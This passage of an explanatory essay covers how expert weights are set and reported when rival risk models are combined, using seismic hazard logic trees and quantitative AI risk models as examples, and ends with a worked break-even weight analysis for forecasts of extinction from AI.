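Evidence about capability does not test the conditional forecasts. If three experts put the risk under rapid progress at 1, 10 and 60 per cent, learning that progress is rapid would not show which is right. Capability also describes an AI system less completely than load describes a bridge's traffic, because two equally capable models can misbehave at different rates.

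The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the forecasts extend to 2100. In the institute's April and May survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and thought that, if so, this would most likely happen around 2050. Slow progress until 2030 may therefore be followed by very capable AI later, and the 2 per cent has to account for that possibility.

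The conditional forecasts also include each expert's guess about how governments and companies will respond, so an analyst who lowers the 10 per cent because regulation seems likely may be counting the same regulation twice. Forecasters could avoid this by making regulation another condition, but three levels of capability, two of regulation and two of model behaviour already make twelve combinations. People would have to supply the risk and weight for each largely by judgement, whereas an engineer can calculate a failure probability for any load from one equation.

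## Setting and reporting weights without outcome data

Records of strong earthquakes usually cover only a few centuries, and fully testing the models that predict them would take thousands of years of data. But engineers must design dams and nuclear plants for the shaking those earthquakes could cause. Since the 1980s, seismologists have combined rival models using weights that experts choose, and they still disagree about what the weights mean.

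### Logic trees and expert panels

A logic tree sets out a modeller's choices in sequence, with a branch for each option. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti 2023) describes a site where nobody is sure whether there are active faults nearby. One model uses the Gutenberg–Richter law, in which the number of earthquakes of magnitude m is 10^(a − bm), where a and b are constants for the region. Another model is based on individual faults.

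Suppose a site has one magnitude-5 earthquake every ten years, and an engineer wants to know how often to expect magnitude 7. Experts give the Gutenberg–Richter model a weight of 0.6 and the fault model a weight of 0.4. Within the Gutenberg–Richter model, they give three values of b weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The weight of a complete path through the logic tree is the product of the weights along it.

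| Path | Weight | Magnitude-7 earthquakes per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Fault model | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Weighted mean | | 2.2 |

Seismologists call this weighted mean the mean hazard. The calculation is the same as in Bayesian model averaging (BMA), except that people set the weights instead of deriving them from marginal likelihoods. According to OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a hazard-analysis program, calculating every path is feasible only for trees with up to a few tens of paths. For larger trees, the program picks paths at random, in proportion to their weights.

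Many large studies set the weights by a procedure that the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published in 1997. A technical integrator reviews the literature and selects the models, a panel of experts evaluates them, and the integrator turns the panel's judgements into weights. Scientists may sit on the panel even if they built one of the models. The experts must agree that the final weights fairly represent the views of the panel or the wider scientific community, but they do not have to agree on which model is right. Analysts could update the weights by Bayes' rule as new recordings arrive, but Zanetti notes that they rarely do.

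Studies usually report the mean hazard because it is the easiest to compute and engineers can use it directly to compare average economic losses. Some report a high percentile instead, typically the 85th or 90th.

### What a weight means

Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn, whom Zanetti quotes, define a model's weight in the tree as a degree of belief that the model is "the one that should be used". *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* (Musson, 2012) treats it as the probability that the model is better than the others considered. Exactly one model on any list must be the best, so the weights can add up to 1 even if no model is true. If a weight were instead the probability that a model is true, every weight should be zero, because all the models are simplifications.

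Musson's definition explains what the weights mean but does not fully justify the average. To apply the law of total probability, we need the earthquake rate we should expect if the fault model is the best on the list. The tree instead uses the rate the fault model predicts, and the two are equal only if the best model is also accurate. If the best model typically gives half the true rate, the mean hazard will be too low however well the experts choose the weights.

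The law also requires the branches to be mutually exclusive (choosing one rules out the others) and collectively exhaustive (together they cover every possibility). Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet these requirements. According to OpenQuake, exclusivity is relatively easy to accept, but exhaustiveness requires complete knowledge of the uncertainty, which nobody has in advance. This is the M-open problem again. Exclusivity can also fail, because two models based on the same earthquake catalogue may be near-copies.

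Bommer and Scherbaum also question which quantity analysts should average. Engineers often design for the level of shaking that has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in fifty years. Suppose two equally weighted models put this level at 0.2 and 0.4 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Averaging the two levels gives 0.30 g. If both models predict that shaking twice as strong is exceeded a quarter as often, averaging the frequencies with which each level is exceeded, then finding the design level, gives 0.32 g. For models that give 0.1 and 0.8 g, the results are 0.45 and 0.57 g respectively. Bommer and Scherbaum suggest that averaging the shaking levels may be more rational given how engineers use the results. But only averaging the frequencies gives the expected number of times that the shaking will exceed the design level, for the same reason that engineers should average failure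 probabilities and not reliability indices.

### The mean or the whole spread

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), object to treating the mean as the hazard. They imagine two boys with biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before each toss, heads will come up 54 per cent of the time.

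The uncertainty in a logic tree is about which branch is right, and the right branch is the same every year. It is as if someone had picked one of four coins at the start and tossed it every time. The long-run frequency of heads would then be 30, 40, 70 or 80 per cent, never the mean of 54 per cent. A long record with 70 per cent heads would contradict the mean, even though it matched one branch exactly. An analyst who tests only the mean against earthquake records may therefore reject a good set of models.

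Marzocchi and colleagues propose ensemble modelling, which treats the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of results that reasonable models could give. For a given level of shaking, the analyst calculates the weighted mean and variance of the branches' probabilities and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to them. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the fitted curve gives an 80 per cent chance that the true probability is between about 0.18 and 0.43.

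In the example of two Italian cities, five earthquake models and three shaking models make a tree with 15 branches. The range from the lowest branch to the highest has only about an 87 per cent chance of containing the true value, so the fitted curve has to allow for values outside that range. The curve also fits well for Los Angeles, where the tree has 7,200 branches. For Redding in northern California, the branches of that same tree form two separate clusters, and the analyst has to judge whether the gap between them is real or would fill up with more models.

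Ensemble modelling has the advantage that the branches don't have to be exclusive or exhaustive. But they must be an unbiased sample, with weights that allow for correlations between models. If all 15 branches share an error, the curve will be in the wrong place.

The best defence of the mean is in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of a review of the 1997 procedure. A rational person would accept the same bet on a coin whether it has yet to be tossed or has landed but is still covered. Likewise, 0.54 is the right probability for the next toss of the unknown coin, even though none of the coins it could be has that frequency.

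The review also argues that percentiles depend on arbitrary modelling choices. Suppose there is an even chance that a hidden fault lies under a site. If it does, the yearly probability of damaging shaking is 2 in 1,000, and otherwise it is zero. One analyst treats the fault's presence as a random feature within a single model, so every percentile is 1 in 1,000. Another gives each possibility its own branch, so the 90th percentile is 2 in 1,000. Both analysts know the same facts, and both get a mean of 1 in 1,000.

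For a single decision based on expected losses, the mean failure probability is enough. The spread matters when many losses depend on the same unknown. An insurer of 1,000 houses in one town can calculate its expected claims from the mean hazard, but its chance of bankruptcy depends on how high the hazard might be, because the same hazard threatens all the houses.

The National Academies add that the mean alone is not enough if later research may change it. Suppose extra steel costs £1 million during construction, but £10 million if a higher estimate of the hazard forces the owner to add it later. Adding it now saves money on average if the chance of such a revision is above 10 per cent, and this chance depends on how uncertain the present estimate is. The review suggests reporting each expert's mean hazard as a rough guide to future revisions. This shows a decision-maker how the decision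 would change if a different expert were making it.

### Confidence instead of precise weights

Zanetti argues that experts should not have to give precise weights when the evidence is poor. One defence of precise weights is that they describe only the experts' own uncertainty, which can be precise even if the evidence is not. Quoting Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, Zanetti replies that a person who struggles to give a precise probability for an event will have just as much trouble giving one for a model.

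Another defence is that weights are merely a convenient way to write down vaguer judgements. Experts often give only verbal assessments, which the integrator converts into numbers. Suppose a panel says that the fault model in the earlier example is the more plausible of the two. The integrator could reasonably give it a weight of 0.6, for a mean hazard of 2.8 earthquakes per 1,000 years, or 0.8, for a mean of 3.4, but the panel did not choose between these figures.

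Zanetti accepts a third argument, that analysts must report uncertainty they cannot reduce, but thinks they should do so with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities instead of single values. Zanetti favours Hill and Bradley's confidence approach, in which an expert gives nested ranges and ranks them by confidence. For example, an engineer might say with low confidence that a failure probability is 1 per cent, with medium confidence that it is between 0.5 and 2 per cent, and with high confidence that it is no more than 5 per cent. The engineer doesn't have to put a number on "medium" or "high".

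Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence. The 1 per cent figure may be good enough for choosing a garden fence, but the designer of a dam should allow for anything up to 5 per cent. The decision-maker then applies a rule to the chosen range, such as maximin expected utility, which selects the option with the best expected result under the least favourable probability in the range.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes a similar distinction. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 per cent. It also has a separate confidence scale, which its guidance says readers should not interpret as probabilities.

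### Two readings of the Italian hazard map

Zanetti compares the two approaches on MPS19, a seismic hazard model of Italy that combines eleven models of earthquake rates. Each model's weight is proportional to the product of its score in tests against data and its score from a panel of experts. The comparison covers only the number of magnitude-4.5 earthquakes in the Italian region each year.

| Way of reporting the result | Earthquakes per year |
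|---|---|
| Weighted mean of the eleven models | 5.7 |
| Main range | 4 to 8 |
| Lowest and highest model | 3 and 17 |
| The two models that the experts rated highest | 4.75 and 6.1 |

The standard approach gives 5.7, or a distribution with 38 per cent of the weight below that value and 62 per cent above it. In Zanetti's version, the experts' confidence centres on two values, 4.75 and 6.1, with wider ranges around each. A single mean does not show that the experts believe the rate is close to one of these values, rather than between them at 5.4.

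Zanetti also thinks experts should judge the final figure directly. In a logic tree, they weight the components and may not realise what those weights imply for the hazard. An expert might consider both top-rated models plausible overall but find their figures for this size of earthquake unconvincing.

A Bayesian could reply that the mean is an expected value, not a belief about the true rate. An insurer who finds rates of 4.75 and 6.1 earthquakes a year equally likely should budget for their average, about 5.4, just as a gambler can expect a die to average 3.5 even though it has no 3.5 face. An analyst who wants to show the split can report the eleven results and their weights. Integrators can also show the experts the final hazard and let them revise weights that lead to an implausible result.

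The confidence approach also needs judgements that are as hard to justify as weights. If the experts' scores add up to 1, as weights normally do, Zanetti's two central models hold only 44 per cent of the total, so the ranking leaves out most of it. Ranking by test results instead would move the centres to 6.2 and 7. If the stakes are high enough for the decision-maker to consider the full range, maximin may lead to planning for 17 earthquakes a year. Only one model gives that figure, so the plan would depend on whether anyone had submitted that model.

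These replies are good reasons to keep using averages in decisions, but they do not answer Zanetti's original complaint that a weight of 0.22 from a panel with little evidence looks more exact than it is. A decision-maker needs to know whether another equally reasonable weight would change the choice.

### Weights in models of AI risk

Researchers who model AI risk have begun to borrow these methods. The organisation SaferAI published one approach in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk down into scenarios and estimate each in six steps:

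1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, such as a certain type of criminal group attacking a certain type of company.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmark tests.
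5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if AI could solve harder and harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $400 million a year.

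The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, which preserves the correlations between that expert's answers. It weights the experts equally, which is simple and transparent but makes the result depend on whom the organisers recruit. Murray and colleagues mention imprecise probabilities as an alternative and note that they can require a lot of computation.

They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario. A cybersecurity expert objected to all three, which is encouraging but does not show that the other nine were right. A language model they used in place of experts closely matched only one of two human groups, so the two groups differed from each other.

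Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk if a few extreme events cause most of the damage. It also does not give a total risk, because they had to model a few scenarios in detail instead of covering them all. Its best feature may be that data can show some of its predictions to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistently collected figures show no rise, that is strong evidence against the model.

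*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on scenarios that nobody has thought of. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. This approach is based on a US programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

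If underwriters give an imagined catastrophe a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $100 billion, it adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who relies on experience and counts only a fifth of this risk underestimates that loss by $80 million. This method adds the expected losses from separate catastrophes instead of dividing weight among them, so it addresses gaps in the list of dangers, not disagreement about any one of them.

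The calculation also assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is "no reality check" without an observed catastrophe, so nobody can verify this assumption. They also warn that analysts who have imagined many scenarios may underestimate the ones they have missed.

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 workshop report discusses combining models. Participants increasingly agreed that the field would need several models, partly because different decisions need different ones. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs cautious, high estimates of risk, whereas a company choosing between safety measures may only need to rank them by usefulness. Many current models cover only part of the danger, so participants thought the models' results might be closer to lower bounds.

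Models with different assumptions can check each other. Jackson and colleagues write that agreement between models should increase confidence, but this is true only if the models do not share the assumption that most affects the result. They also suggest BMA weights, which would depend on predictive skill. Nobody can measure this skill without observed catastrophes, so the weights would be mostly prior weights, as in a logic tree.

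Even without weights, several models can be useful if they support the same action. Two models may estimate yearly damage from cyberattacks at $1 billion and $20 billion, yet both may rank better monitoring above staff training. A decision-maker who can afford only one can choose monitoring without deciding which model is right.

Workshop participants proposed partial checks for validating models. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones affect the result most. They can also compare individual steps with experiments, such as trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. These checks can reveal a fragile or mistaken component, but a model that passes them may still be wrong about how the steps lead to catastrophe. Participants also wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and to revise the model when that evidence changes, not just on fixed dates.

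### The break-even weight

A decision-maker often doesn't need the exact weights, only whether the averaged probability is above or below the level that would justify action. If two models give a low and a high probability, and t is this threshold, the average reaches t when the weight of the high model is

w* = (t − low) / (high − low)

This is the break-even weight. The formula comes from setting the linear pool of the two probabilities equal to t.

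In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would adopt a costly safety measure if the probability were at least 1 per cent. The break-even weight on the experts' forecast is then (1 − 0.38)/(3 − 0.38), or about 24 per cent.

| Weight of the higher forecast | Averaged probability of extinction | Adopt the measure? |
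|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% | No |
| 10% | 0.64% | No |
| 24% | 1.0% | Break-even |
| 50% | 1.7% | Yes |
| 90% | 2.7% | Yes |

The government now only has to decide whether the experts' forecast deserves a weight of at least 24 per cent, which is easier than finding the right weights. To reject the measure, officials would have to consider the superforecasters' forecast more than three times as credible as the experts'. The two groups' records on the tournament's resolved questions do not justify such a strong preference.

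A report for a decision-maker should give each model's failure probability, the average for a range of weights, and the break-even weight for the decision. It should also explain why the models differ, because someone who knows only the probabilities has little basis for choosing a weight.

### When it settles the decision

If every weight that informed people would defend is on the same side of the break-even weight, all of those weights lead to the same decision. No weight is needed if the threshold is outside the range of the forecasts. For example, both tournament forecasts support the measure at a threshold of 0.3 per cent, and neither does at 4 per cent.

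Whether uncertainty about a weight affects a decision depends on the acceptable failure rate, as the timber models show. In the earlier illustration, the Canadian and gamma-process models gave 1.35 and 6.2 failures in 1,000, and the gamma-process model's weight could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. If a builder will accept up to 5 failures in 1,000, the break-even weight is 0.75, so the timber is acceptable at any weight in that range. If the limit is 2 in 1,000, the break-even weight is 0.13, which falls inside the range, and the published weight of 0.12 is far too uncertain to determine whether the timber is acceptable.

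Uncertainty about the threshold can be just as important. For the extinction forecasts, raising the threshold from 0.5 per cent to 2 per cent raises the break-even weight from 5 per cent to 62 per cent. People who agree on the forecasts and the weights may still disagree about the measure because they value its costs differently.

The break-even weight also depends on the pooling rule. If the two forecasts are different readings of the same evidence rather than rival hypotheses, a logarithmic pool may be more suitable. With that pool, the break-even weight for a 1 per cent threshold rises to 47 per cent, so an analyst who gives the groups equal weight would still narrowly recommend the measure.

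Using a single threshold also assumes that the measure works equally well under both models. Suppose the measure costs 10 units and prevents 2 units of expected harm under the low-risk model and 40 under the high-risk one. Adopting it loses 8 units if the low-risk model is right and gains 30 if the high-risk model is right, so the break-even weight on the high-risk model is 8/(8 + 30), or 21 per cent. If the measure could not prevent the danger that the high-risk model describes, no weight on that model would justify adopting it.

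The most serious limitation is that both forecasts may be wrong. Suppose a third model puts the probability of extinction at 25 per cent, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent gets the rest of the weight. The average probability reaches 1 per cent once the third model has a weight of 2.5 per cent. It is hard to say whether an untested model deserves a weight of 1 per cent or 5 per cent, so adding a credible third model like this could cast doubt on a decision that seemed settled with two.

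When reasonable weights fall on both sides of the 24 per cent threshold, averaging does not settle whether to adopt the measure. If officials would defend any weight from 10 to 50 per cent for the experts' forecast, the averaged probability of extinction ranges from 0.64 to 1.7 per cent. Under the confidence approach, they can say that they are adopting the measure because the stakes are high, without claiming to know that the right weight is above the threshold. They could also look for a cheaper measure with a lower threshold, or one that they can reverse if the evidence changes.
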